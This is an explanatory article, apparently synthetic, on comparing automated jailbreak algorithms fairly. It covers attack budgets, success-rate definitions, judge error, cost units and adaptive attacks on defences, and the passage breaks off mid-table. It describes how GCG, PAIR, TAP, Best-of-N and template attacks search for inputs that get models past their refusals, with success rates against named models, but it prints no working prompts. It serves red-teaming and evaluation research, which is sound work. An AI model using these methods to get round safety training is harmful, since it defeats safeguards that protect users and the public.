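# How to compare automated jailbreak algorithms fairly

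## What jailbreak algorithms do and how their success is scored

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand. Since 2023, much of the research has gone into programs that search for jailbreaks automatically, partly because developers want to find a model's weak points before release and human testers can't try enough inputs. These programs are called jailbreak algorithms, or attacks for short. Papers usually rank them by the percentage of harmful requests on which they succeed.

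A request is one harmful task from a test set, such as writing a phishing email. The target model is the model under attack. A judge, which may be a person, a set of rules or another language model, reads the target's response and decides whether it counts as a success. With these pieces Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the whole task in one line. Given a request G, find an input P such that

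JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where LLM(P) is the target's response to P, and P may be any string of text at all.

LLM(P) is often not a fixed quantity, despite the notation. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so a model may refuse an input once and comply with it the next time. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) therefore write the response as a random draw from a distribution that depends on P. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) resubmitted inputs that had already worked once, and only about a fifth of the new responses were harmful. Some researchers suppress most of this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, while others deliberately leave it on.

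Each response that the target generates is one target call. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, count several responses to one batched query as several calls, which closes an obvious loophole. They allow the attack a budget of B target calls on each request, and give request i a score sᵢ of 1 if the judge accepts any response within that budget and 0 if it accepts none. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average over all n requests:

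ASR@B = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

An attack that succeeds on 120 of 200 requests, with a budget of 20 calls per request, has an ASR@20 of 60%, whether each success took one call or all 20.

Papers calculate ASR with different denominators. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of an attack's inputs that work. If an attack writes ten inputs for every request and exactly one of the ten works each time, its ASR is 10% when counted by input and 100% when counted by request. Counting requests is the natural choice when attacks have a budget, because the budget limits how many inputs the attack may try and the score records whether any of them worked.

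### Four ways to search

Attacks differ mainly in how they pick the next input to try, and this largely determines what they consume.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known gradient-based attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG appends a string of 20 tokens (word fragments) to the unchanged request. It searches for a string that raises the probability that the target model will begin its response by agreeing to the request, on the theory that a model that starts to comply usually continues. In each cycle, GCG uses the model's internal weights to compute a gradient, which estimates how each possible token change would affect that probability, and shortlists 256 replacements for each position. It then draws 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each one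 and keeps the best. The cycle is repeated 500 times.

That comes to 256,000 runs of the model for one request. Mazeika and colleagues put the time at 20 minutes per input on a high-end graphics processor, for a small target of 7 billion parameters. Almost none of these runs produces a response, because the program only reads off probabilities. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore count 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes through the model for GCG, plus one generated response. GCG makes about as few target calls as an attack can, but it requires a great deal of computation.

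GCG also needs the model's weights, so it can't directly attack a model available only through a commercial interface. An attacker can instead build the string on open models and send it to the closed one. Zou and colleagues tried a handful of such strings on each request and succeeded on 86.6% of 388 requests against GPT-3.5 and 2.1% against Claude 2.

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send text to the target model and read its replies without access to its weights. A second language model, the attacker model, writes an input. The target responds, the judge scores the response, and the attacker model reads the exchange and writes a revised input. Chao and colleagues run 30 of these conversations in parallel, each for at most three rounds, so PAIR makes at most 90 target calls per request. That count excludes calls to the attacker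 model and the judge, each of which runs about as often as the target.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), introduced in *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), adds branching and pruning to the same loop. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations on every surviving input. An evaluator model discards the off-topic ones, the target answers the rest, and the ten best-scoring inputs go on to the next round, for at most ten rounds. On 50 requests against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% with an average of 22.5 target calls. When Mehrotra and colleagues switched off the pruning of off-topic inputs, the average rose to 55.4 calls and success fell to 72%. When they switched off branching instead, success fell to 48%, even though they repeated the weakened attack up to 40 times to compensate. Pruning adds calls to the evaluator model but reduces calls to the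 target.

Best-of-N has no attacker model either. It makes small random alterations to the text of the request, sends the altered version to the target, and repeats this until the judge accepts a response or it has made N attempts. Nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. When Hughes and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet each plain request once, it complied with 0.6% of them. With 100 altered versions of each request, the figure was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. Running Best-of-N consists almost entirely of calling the target and judging each response. Against GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 in total and succeeded on half of the requests.

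Another method uses fixed templates, which are prewritten texts with a slot for the request. A study by He and colleagues tested three published sets of five to eight templates each, sending every template once at temperature zero. A larger budget cannot help once every template has been tried. The recorded effort is very small because it excludes the earlier work of writing the templates and discarding those that failed. Chao and colleagues used ten templates from a public website as a baseline for PAIR and warned that choosing the most successful ones had introduced a strong selection bias.

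### Attacks as heuristics

None of these procedures is guaranteed to succeed. Operations research, which applies mathematics to problems such as routing and scheduling, has worked with such methods for decades and calls them heuristics. Rardin's *Tutorial* defines heuristic optimisation as the search for good feasible solutions that may not be optimal, and adds that it accounts for most of the optimisation work in industrial engineering practice. People use heuristics because there are too many candidates to check them all. Llama 2, one of GCG's early targets, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and a GCG run examines 256,000 of them.

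Most attacks also share two features that make heuristics hard to compare: they are random, and they have settings. GCG picks its candidate swaps at random, PAIR samples from its attacker model, and Best-of-N relies almost entirely on random sampling. A template set at temperature zero is the exception to this randomness. As for settings, Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, advise researchers to distinguish an algorithm from an algorithm instance, which is the algorithm with every setting filled in. TAP with four branches and TAP with two are different instances, and a published ASR applies to only one of them.

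Theory is not much help in choosing between heuristics. Theoretical results on running time are usually bounds on how it grows with problem size, and Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues observe that these bounds don't normally yield a concrete performance figure. Researchers therefore have to compare heuristics by experiment. *Experimental evaluation of heuristic optimization algorithms* (2001) describes the standard procedure, which is to run the methods on a collection of specific instances and compare their solution quality and computational burden.

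The terms used to compare optimization heuristics apply fairly directly to jailbreak algorithms. A problem instance, such as a set of cities for a travelling salesman to visit, becomes one request put to one target model. Running time becomes the number of calls to the target and any other models the attack uses. A solution becomes an input whose response the judge accepts. Solution quality is only yes or no, so testers count how many requests the attack succeeds on within its budget, whereas an operations researcher would measure how short a tour the heuristic found in an hour.

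Optimisation researchers have long warned against making claims about an algorithm beyond the kinds of instance tested, and the warning also applies to jailbreak algorithms. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attacks and 33 target models and found that every attack had a low ASR on at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack.

A jailbreak counts as a success only if a judge classifies it as one, and judges make mistakes. The length of a salesman's tour, by contrast, is the same no matter who adds it up. To choose a judge for JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues compared six automatic candidates with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses. The best candidate, a prompted Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time and counted as successes 11.6% of the responses that the experts had rejected. A string-matching rule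 from the GCG work did so for 64.2% of them. The experts agreed with one another only about 95% of the time.

Some attacks optimize a proxy instead of the judge's verdict. GCG, for example, tries to maximize the probability that the model's response begins by agreeing to the request. Zou and colleagues found that this proxy can be misleading when the final target is a different model. In the second half of a run, GCG's measure of progress had flattened out, and success against closed models began to fall.

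The instances can also change, because a developer can alter or withdraw a commercial model without notice, whereas a set of cities published in the 1990s still poses the same problem today. One popular template succeeded on 90% of the JailbreakBench requests against the open model Vicuna and on none against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it. Testing that template now shows how strong it is today, but little about how it would have compared with its rivals when it was new. Mazeika and colleagues also trained an open model as their judge because a closed one might change or become unavailable within a year.

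### The shared test sets

Much of the work still uses three collections of requests from 2023 and 2024. AdvBench, released with GCG in July 2023, contains 500 harmful strings, which the attack must get the target to reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours, phrased as instructions, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as success. Many authors have used only part of it. The TAP experiments, for instance, used 50 requests that the developers of PAIR had selected.

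HarmBench followed in February 2024. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers and considered the results essentially incomparable. HarmBench contains 510 behaviours, of which 200 are "standard" requests that stand on their own, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context, and 110 involve an image. It reserves 100 behaviours for developing attacks and defences and 410 for the final test.

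JailbreakBench, also from 2024, is smaller, with 100 requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of them and took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and an earlier competition. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which helps identify models and defences that refuse too much. The project also runs a public leaderboard.

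All three sets have defects, including their small size, but researchers still commonly use them to compare results. Beyer and colleagues note that even leading AI companies with large private test sets use the public ones to compare their results with academic work. In 2026, He and colleagues used the 200 standard requests from HarmBench and all 100 from JailbreakBench. The name of a set doesn't fully identify the requests used, however. The Best-of-N results above are also reported on HarmBench, but they use only 159 of its standard requests.

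### Two success rates, two budgets

In a hypothetical example, two papers test two attacks on the same 100 requests, with the same target model and judge.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per request | 500 target calls | 20 target calls |
| ASR within 20 calls | not reported | 60% |
| ASR within 500 calls | 80% | not reported |

The headline rates, 80% for A and 60% for B, don't show which attack is stronger, because A had 25 times as many calls per request. A may have reached 70% within its first 20 calls, which would beat B at that budget too, or it may have reached only 10%. With another 480 calls, B might have overtaken A, or it might have stalled at 60%, as an attack with a fixed set of templates does once it has tried them all. If B is ahead at 20 calls and A is ahead at 500, the ranking depends on which budget the reader cares about.

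## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

The purpose of the comparison determines which of those two budgets matters. A company choosing an attack for its routine safety tests needs a ranking at a budget it can use, whereas a researcher may want to know why one attack works well. Others want to find out whether a defence holds or whether a model has a particular weakness. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues advise settling the goal first, because it affects the choice of test problems, algorithm settings, performance measures and statistics.

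| Aim | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rank attacks | Which attack succeeds on more requests at a given cost? | Success rates for complete attacks, measured the same way, at the same budget, on requests and targets like those of interest |
| Explain an attack | Which component makes it work, and why? | Versions of the attack that differ in one component, and a prediction that could turn out wrong |
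| Test a defence | How often could a determined attacker get through? | Attacks redesigned to beat that defence, with a generous budget |
| Show that a weakness exists | Can anyone get the model to comply with this kind of request? | One confirmed example that other people can reproduce |

Showing that a weakness exists takes the least evidence. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise most comparisons of attack success rates but exempt this use, which they liken to an existence proof. The tester can use any budget, abandon an attack halfway and choose requests on a hunch, any of which would invalidate a ranking. But finding nothing doesn't show that the model is safe, because the search may have been poor.

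*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) aims to turn published attacks into working code, so its main benchmark runs each attack with the settings from that attack's original paper and doesn't impose a common budget. This suits checking whether published results hold up. The results shouldn't be read as a ranking at equal budgets, which is why the study reports the attacks' token use alongside their success rates.

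### Hooker's objection to races

Operations researchers were arguing about whether experiments should rank algorithms or explain their performance long before jailbreaks existed. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) compared most experiments on heuristics to track meets. An investigator races a new algorithm against established ones on standard problems and publishes if it wins. Hooker thought these races were rarely fair because of tuning and the choice of test problems, which later sections discuss. But his main complaint was that even a perfectly fair race would show only which algorithm is better, not why.

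Each competitor contains every clever technique its developer could think of, so two finished algorithms differ in many ways at once, and nobody can tell which difference explains the result. Developers learn what individual techniques contribute while tinkering with an early version, but they do this informally and seldom publish what they find. Hooker asked his readers to imagine structural engineers who learned only from competitions between complete bridges. They would get a few results a year and would struggle to extract general knowledge from them. Real engineers also test materials in a laboratory, and Hooker wanted the same kind of controlled experiment for algorithms.

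His example was the satisfiability problem. Given a set of logical formulas, it asks whether there is a way to make each variable true or false so that every formula comes out true. There is no way to do it for these four:

x or y; x or not-y; not-x or y; not-x or not-y.

Some of the best algorithms of the time picked a variable, tried setting it to true, simplified the remaining formulas and picked another variable, backing up whenever a formula became false. The branching rule, which picks the next variable, seemed to explain their success. A competition between finished programs couldn't confirm this, because the programs differed in many other ways. Hooker's remedy was to compare programs that were identical except for the branching rule.

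That kind of experiment shows whether the rule matters. To find out why some rules are better than others, Hooker and V. Vinay tested two explanations: that good rules steer the search towards branches likely to contain a solution, and that good rules simplify the remaining problem as much as possible. They built mathematical models of both, used them to predict which rules would do well, and then ran the rules in deliberately plain programs. The results agreed with the predictions from the second explanation but not with those from the first, which failed badly. The programs were slower than some already in the literature, so the study would have achieved nothing if judged only on speed.

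Hooker also recommended measuring whatever the explanation is about. Both explanations led to predictions about the size of the search, so he argued for counting search steps instead of measuring running time, which also depends on the machine and the programmer's skill.

### Why people still need rankings

Someone who has to choose an attack soon can't wait for a theory of why attacks work. Hooker thought benchmarks were appropriate for developing and assessing finished products, but objected to their use as the main method of research. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues are more favourable to competitions. They think these help users select an algorithm and give researchers an incentive to try new ideas, but warn that competitors may overfit to the test problems.

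In *Benchmarking that Matters*, Kononova, van Stein and colleagues (2025) draw a similar line between academic benchmarking, meant to produce knowledge, and industrial benchmarking, meant to support a decision. They complain that people often use a test set built for one purpose to serve the other. For example, a popular collection of mathematical test functions includes both a round bowl and a very elongated one. Comparing an algorithm's results on the two shows how well it copes with elongation. An average over the whole collection means very little, because its designers chose the functions to isolate particular difficulties, not to represent the problems users have. A set of harmful requests designed to isolate one factor, such as request length, would be just as unsuitable for picking an overall winner.

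Even a well-run ranking doesn't fully explain why an attack succeeds. When He and colleagues gave attacks up to 100 target calls per request, ReNeLLM was the most successful, with an average success rate of 98.7% across five target models. ReNeLLM uses an attacker model to rewrite the request and then embeds it in a structured scenario. The result is useful to anyone who needs to attack similar models, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from the rewriting and how much from the scenario.

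The same study reports a more puzzling result for AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that chooses its next strategy based on the target's last response. It succeeded on 92% of requests against the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, but on only 38.5% and 16% against two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models refuse in such uniform language that the attack has little to learn from. This is plausible, and a researcher could test it by attacking the Llama model again, replacing each of its refusals with the same stock sentence before it reaches the attack, and checking whether the success rate falls.

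### Changing one component at a time

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) provides software for this kind of experiment on attacks such as GCG. It divides an attack into the target model, the input text with its target response, the loss (the number to minimise) and the optimiser (the search method). A researcher can replace any of these without changing the others.

In their largest experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif varied only the optimiser. They ran 14 optimisers against four open models, with the same loss, the same 15 harmful requests, three random seeds per request and the same cap on computation. They then ranked the optimisers by the lowest loss each one reached. This follows Hooker's advice, since an optimiser is meant to reduce the loss, and whether a low loss leads to a harmful response is a separate question. Ben-Tov and Sharif also ranked the optimisers by the harmfulness of the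 responses, and the two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.90.

GCG had an average rank of about 4.5. PAL, a variant that samples its candidates slightly differently, did better, at about 3. RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, ranked about 5. Ben-Tov and Sharif stress that RAL roughly matches GCG without using gradients. But RAL and GCG also differ in how they sample candidates, so their similar ranks don't show that the gradient is useless. The controlled comparison is between PAL and RAL. Removing the gradient from PAL worsens the average rank by about two places, and the study's statistical test treats any gap above 1.48 as significant. So the gradient helps, but a small change in the sampling seems to matter nearly as much.

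*ADAPT* (2026) offers a possible reason why the gradient doesn't help more. In its experiments, the token changes that actually reduced the loss came almost evenly from all parts of GCG's gradient-based shortlist, so a change's rank on the list barely predicted whether it would help. But the task was to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, and the gradient may be more informative for jailbreaks.

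Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested eight published improvements to attacks of this type, adding each one separately to the same basic attack on a single model. They tried the string from each run on 100 new requests. Changing the loss brought no consistent gain. Changing the search's target response from a stock phrase of agreement to something closer to the model's own wording made the typical string more than 1.5 times as successful. A handwritten template did best, but further tests showed that most of its success came from the template and little from the optimisation. Someone who only ranked the complete attacks would probably have credited the optimiser.

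The same approach works for black-box attacks, as in the TAP experiments that switched off pruning and branching in turn.

One limitation of changing a single component is that components can depend on each other. Suppose an attack combines rewriting with a scenario, and the four possible versions have these success rates:

| | No scenario | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 10% | 30% |
| Rewriting | 30% | 80% |

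Removing the rewriting from the full attack lowers its success by 50 percentage points, but adding rewriting to the bare attack raises it by only 20. Both figures are correct, but reporting only one gives a misleading idea of what rewriting contributes. Hooker recommended factorial designs, which test every combination of the factors under study, partly because they reveal such interactions. The number of combinations grows quickly, so these designs are practical for only a few components.

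### What a success rate estimates

Whether the aim is to rank attacks or explain them, the experiment ends by comparing two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues set out conditions under which such a comparison is meaningful. In their hypothetical example, a new jailbreak succeeds on 65% of requests and an older one on 40%. The first number is larger, but calling the new jailbreak better also implies that the difference extends beyond the tested requests and that success rate is a reasonable indicator of what "better" means.

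Statisticians use the word estimand for the underlying quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate. Here it is the probability that an attack succeeds, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers need an explicit threat model to define it. Their threat model has three parts:

- a success criterion, which specifies exactly which responses count as harmful;
- a distribution of requests, meaning the range of harmful tasks that the claim is about and how common each one is;
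- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources, information and access to the model.

The estimand also depends on how the results of several attempts combine into one verdict per request. One-shot success takes a single response to each request and asks how often it is harmful. Best-of-K success takes K responses and asks how often at least one of them is harmful. If a single response to some request has probability p of being harmful, and the responses are independent, then the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

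1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Best-of-K success is the average of this quantity over all requests, whereas one-shot success is the average of p.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing two rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands are worth comparing. Their analogy is a clinical trial that reports three-year survival for patients on the standard treatment and two-year survival for patients on a new one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be worthless. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate is a good measurement of its own estimand. A rate fails this condition if the test requests don't represent the intended range or if the judge departs from the success criterion. Later sections cover both problems.

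Precision alone doesn't make an estimand useful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that someone could define a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus". Anyone could measure that accurately, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

### 89% against 31%

Their main example is from 2023, when Huang and colleagues compared their own attack, Generation Exploitation, with GCG on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective.

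Generation Exploitation leaves the request's wording alone and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as the temperature. Huang and colleagues generated eight responses with each of 49 combinations of settings, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model selected the most promising one for the judge to assess. For GCG, they ran the usual 500 steps and generated a single response with the final string. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore essentially a best-of-392 rate, whereas GCG had only one attempt per request to reach its 31%.

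The formula shows how much difference this can make. For a request on which a single response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

Even a chance of one in a thousand becomes 1 − 0.999³⁹² ≈ 0.32. In other words, an attack with a one-shot success rate of 0.1% on every request would slightly outscore GCG's 31% if it had 392 attempts and GCG had one. (The calculation assumes independent responses with the same chance of success under every setting, so it is only a rough guide to what happened in the experiment.)

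Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison in which GCG gets the same number of attempts as Generation Exploitation. GCG produces a candidate string at each of its 500 steps, so a tester could take 392 of these, generate a response to each, and count the request as a success if any response is harmful. This is feasible, since Beyer and colleagues judged GCG's string at every step in some of their experiments and reported the cumulative success rate. Generation Exploitation might still have the higher success rate against Llama 2 13B, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. Even with equal numbers of responses, GCG would require more computation.

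Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of the original study. Using 100 requests and two Llama 2 models, they generated 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 combinations of settings. One-shot success stayed at around 20% under almost all combinations, falling only at the highest temperatures, but best-of-49 success rose considerably with temperature. The settings that the original study had presented as making the models more vulnerable made little difference for an attacker with a single attempt.

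The best-of-K rate can rise while the one-shot rate stays flat, because only the best-of-K rate depends on how the chance of success is spread across requests. Suppose a model always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest. Its one-shot and best-of-10 rates are both 20%, because repeating a request doesn't change the outcome. If it instead has a 20% chance of complying with every request, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-10 rate is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Higher temperatures seem to have moved the Llama models some way from the first pattern towards the second. Many requests that had practically no chance of success gained a small one, while others became less likely to succeed. A one-shot average alone is therefore not enough to calculate a best-of-K rate, and two attacks may swap ranks when the measure changes.

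Attacks based on templates raise a similar problem. Suppose an attack has ten templates, each of which works on a different tenth of the requests. The attack scores 100% if the tester counts a request as a success when any template works, but only 10% if the tester uses the single best template on every request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use the name "Top-1" for the first measure and others use it for the second.

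The right estimand depends on the attacker. A best-of-K rate better describes someone who can read each reply and keep trying, with K set to the number of tries they can realistically make. One-shot success suits an attacker who gets a single chance. Beyer and colleagues add that making many cheap attempts may save an attacker money but also looks suspicious, because the provider sees a stream of very similar inputs. They want papers to separate the two kinds of attack clearly, partly because each additional response gives the judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success.

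### Testing a defence

A fair comparison of existing attacks is also the wrong experiment for measuring how well a defence works, because it tests those attacks unchanged. A real attacker who learns about the defence can adapt the attack to it, and the defender needs to know how often that attacker succeeds.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives formal definitions that make the gap clear. For a given set of attacks, one can measure the average success rate, the success rate of the strongest single attack, or the success rate of an attacker who picks the best attack for each input. Each rate is at least as high as the one before it. Suppose three attacks succeed on 10%, 20% and 30% of requests. The average is 20% and the strongest attack's rate is 30%, but an attacker who picks the best attack for each request could reach 60% if no two attacks succeed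 on the same request. Someone who designs a fourth attack around the defence's weak points might reach an even higher rate.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the gap can be. The paper examines 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. Many had tested against a fixed set of known attacks, or had run a general-purpose attack without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They used familiar search methods and human testers, so the higher success rates came largely from adaptation and effort.

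Nasr and colleagues had good reason to depart from several rules of fair comparison. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how little computing power that would take, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of it. They also chose whichever attack seemed most promising against each defence. Their figures don't rank the attacks, because that would have required running every attack against all 12 defences. They warn that the figures don't rank the defences either, because they tested them on different tasks.

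Fixed attacks are still somewhat useful for testing defences. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, recommends combining adaptive attacks with attacks that the developers kept out of the defence's training. The held-out attacks test whether the protection extends to other attacks of a known kind, and the adaptive ones test whether an attacker can get around it. A defence that does well only against held-out attacks may block certain attacks without making the model much harder to break.

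Sometimes an existing attack needs very little adaptation to defeat a defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts how Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack that a defence's developers had used, and then succeeded on every request against both released models. The attack manipulates the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which an ordinary user can't do. The result is therefore better evidence about the original evaluation than about the risk from people typing into a chat window.

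Failure to break a defence is weaker evidence than success, because a better attack may exist. How researchers combine results from several adaptive attacks also matters. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that six adaptive attacks beat a newer defence 2.92% of the time on average when it protected Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The strongest attack succeeded 7.5% of the time. If all six faced the same tasks, an attacker free to try each of them would succeed on at least 7.5% of the tasks, and on as many as 17.5% (6 × 2.92%) if no two attacks succeeded on the same task. That range is more informative than the average for a defender worried about the worst case.

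## Choosing a unit of cost and counting everything spent

Two budgets can be equal in one unit and very unequal in another. A limit of 100 target calls per request would hardly affect GCG, which needs only one, but it would stop Best-of-N long before it finished its 10,000 attempts. A limit on computation could do the opposite. The tester therefore has to decide which unit to equalise, which others to record, and which parts of an attack's resource use to count.

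### What each unit measures

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | When a tester can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Exposure to the provider's limits and monitoring | Length of responses; all work done away from the target | Always |
| Attacker calls | Reliance on a second model to write inputs | Size of that model; length of its texts | Always |
| Judge calls | Reliance on feedback about responses | Size of the judge; whether the attack or only the tester needed the verdict | Always |
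| Tokens | Amount of text read and written | Size of the models | Always on open models; usually on commercial ones, from usage records |
| FLOPs | Computation by every model, including gradients | Prices, delays and the risk of detection | By estimate on open models; by guesswork on closed ones |
| Wall-clock time | Delay for the attacker, including queues | Amount and quality of hardware | Always, but only for one set-up |
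| Money | The bill | Anything the attacker gets free; suspended accounts | When the tester pays per use or knows a rental price |

Calls are easy to count, but they vary widely in size. He et al. allow ordinary target models up to 1,024 tokens per response and reasoning models up to 3,072, while a refusal may be one sentence long, yet each response counts as one call. Counting tokens corrects for length but not for model size. An attacker model with 70 billion parameters requires about ten times as much computation per token as one with 7 billion.

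Floating-point operations, or FLOPs, account for both. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For each token it processes, a language model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a total, so a model with N parameters needs about 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) relies on these approximations, as do the other FLOPs studies below. The formula requires N, which the developers of closed models seldom publish.

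The main problem with wall-clock time is that an attack can do far more search in a minute on a fast processor than on a slow one. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* when they tested BEAST, an attack that normally stops after one minute. They considered this limit incomparable with the other attacks' stopping rules and let BEAST run for longer. Wall-clock time does reflect how much of the work can run in parallel, which the other units miss. PAIR's parallel conversations let it make 90 target calls in three rounds, whereas an attack that must read each response before writing the next input needs 90 rounds.

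Measuring cost in money lets us add up everything spent, including on closed models. But prices change, and a university with idle processors might pay almost nothing for a run that would cost someone else thousands of dollars. A later section looks at a leaderboard that reports cost in money.

### Target calls or FLOPs?

The main dispute is over which unit to put on the horizontal axis. He and colleagues equalise target calls across attacks and track attacker calls separately. Target calls are the only kind that every black-box attack makes, since only some use an attacker model or an auxiliary judge. A tester can count them on a closed model as easily as on an open one. Providers also restrict them through quotas and rate limits, and by warning or suspending users who keep sending harmful requests. He and colleagues cite providers' web pages for this but don't estimate how many calls an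 attacker could make before a provider reacted, so their argument supports having a limit but not any particular number.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) equalises target calls for similar reasons, but its experiments show that this can leave out a lot of computation. In one group, each attack had 15 target calls per request. Several of these attacks used strings already optimised on open models, and the budget didn't include that optimisation. In another group, TAP and an attack called PAP each had 80 target calls. TAP's attacker model had 13 billion parameters and PAP's had 70 billion, but running these models didn't count towards the budget.

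Counting only target calls omits the most work for attacks that operate inside the model. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) introduces one that averages about two target calls per success, because most of its work is internal passes that produce no response. The paper therefore also reports internal passes, FLOPs and elapsed time per success. In one comparison, it gives rival attacks as many attempts as fit within the same number of FLOPs.

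Ehghaghi and colleagues propose FLOPs as the main unit for all attacks. They start from the "work factor" in computer security, the effort needed to break a system, and argue that a model is safer if breaking it takes more effort than the result is worth. FLOPs don't depend on the processor or on how efficiently it runs the software, and they put gradient steps, attacker calls and judge calls on a single scale. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also uses FLOPs to compare four types of attack: gradient-style optimisation, refinement by an attacker model, repeated sampling and genetic search.

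According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, anyone can convert FLOPs into energy, processor time or dollars using a factor that depends on the hardware or contract, so the ranking of attacks stays the same. This works only if the same factor applies to every model involved. Suppose one attack uses 100 trillion FLOPs (TFLOPs) on the target and 10 on its attacker model, while another uses 10 and 150. The first needs less computation, 110 TFLOPs against 160. But if the target's provider charges three times as much per FLOP as it costs to run the attacker model, the first attack costs 310 units and the second 180.

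The unit can also determine which improvements look worthwhile. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that generating 50 responses instead of one raised GCG's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 65%. The paper estimates that a GCG step on this model takes about 330 TFLOPs, while processing an input and generating a 256-token response takes 7. After 250 steps, the 49 extra responses add less than half a percent to the computation. But they multiply the number of target calls by 50, which matters little on an open model but would stand out to a commercial provider.

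Studies that all measure computation in FLOPs can still disagree about which attacks are most efficient. Wang and colleagues found that attacks based on prompting tended to use computation more efficiently than optimisation-based ones, and Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that templates and PAIR needed less computation than GCG. Boreiko and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On ten open models, the best attack in their study was PRS, which searches at random for a string to add to a prewritten template. It succeeded on 89% of requests on average, compared with 28% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. The studies used different targets, settings and versions of the attacks, so the disagreement could have several explanations. One is that FLOPs leave out the work that went into PRS's ready-made templates and strings. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that these mask how much effort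 the attack really takes, and that a look-up table of finished jailbreaks would count as zero FLOPs.

The best unit to equalise is the resource the attacker would run out of first. For a closed commercial model that is probably calls to the target, and for an open model on the attacker's own hardware it is computation. Whichever unit the tester chooses, the log should record every call to every model, with its input and output tokens, and every gradient step. Readers can then work out FLOPs or dollars themselves, which they couldn't do for the number of calls if the tester reported only total FLOPs.

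### A worked example, with and without the judge

Ehghaghi and colleagues' formulas show how much a total can depend on what it includes. Let the target have N_T parameters and write L_R tokens per response, and let the judge have N_J parameters and read L_J tokens. One step of a template attack then costs

2·N_T·L_R + 2·N_J·L_J.

PAIR adds a call to the attacker model. GCG adds its search. Ehghaghi and colleagues had it test 128 candidate strings per step, a quarter of the original number, and charged three further forward passes for the gradient. With L_O tokens in the text being optimised, the extra cost is

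(128 + 3)·2·N_T·L_O.

Take a target with 7 billion parameters that writes 250 tokens, an optimised text of 100 tokens, and a judge with 8 billion parameters that reads 2,000 tokens. For PAIR, assume an attacker model with 7 billion parameters that processes 1,000 tokens. In TFLOPs, one step costs:

| | Without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 3.5 | 35.5 |
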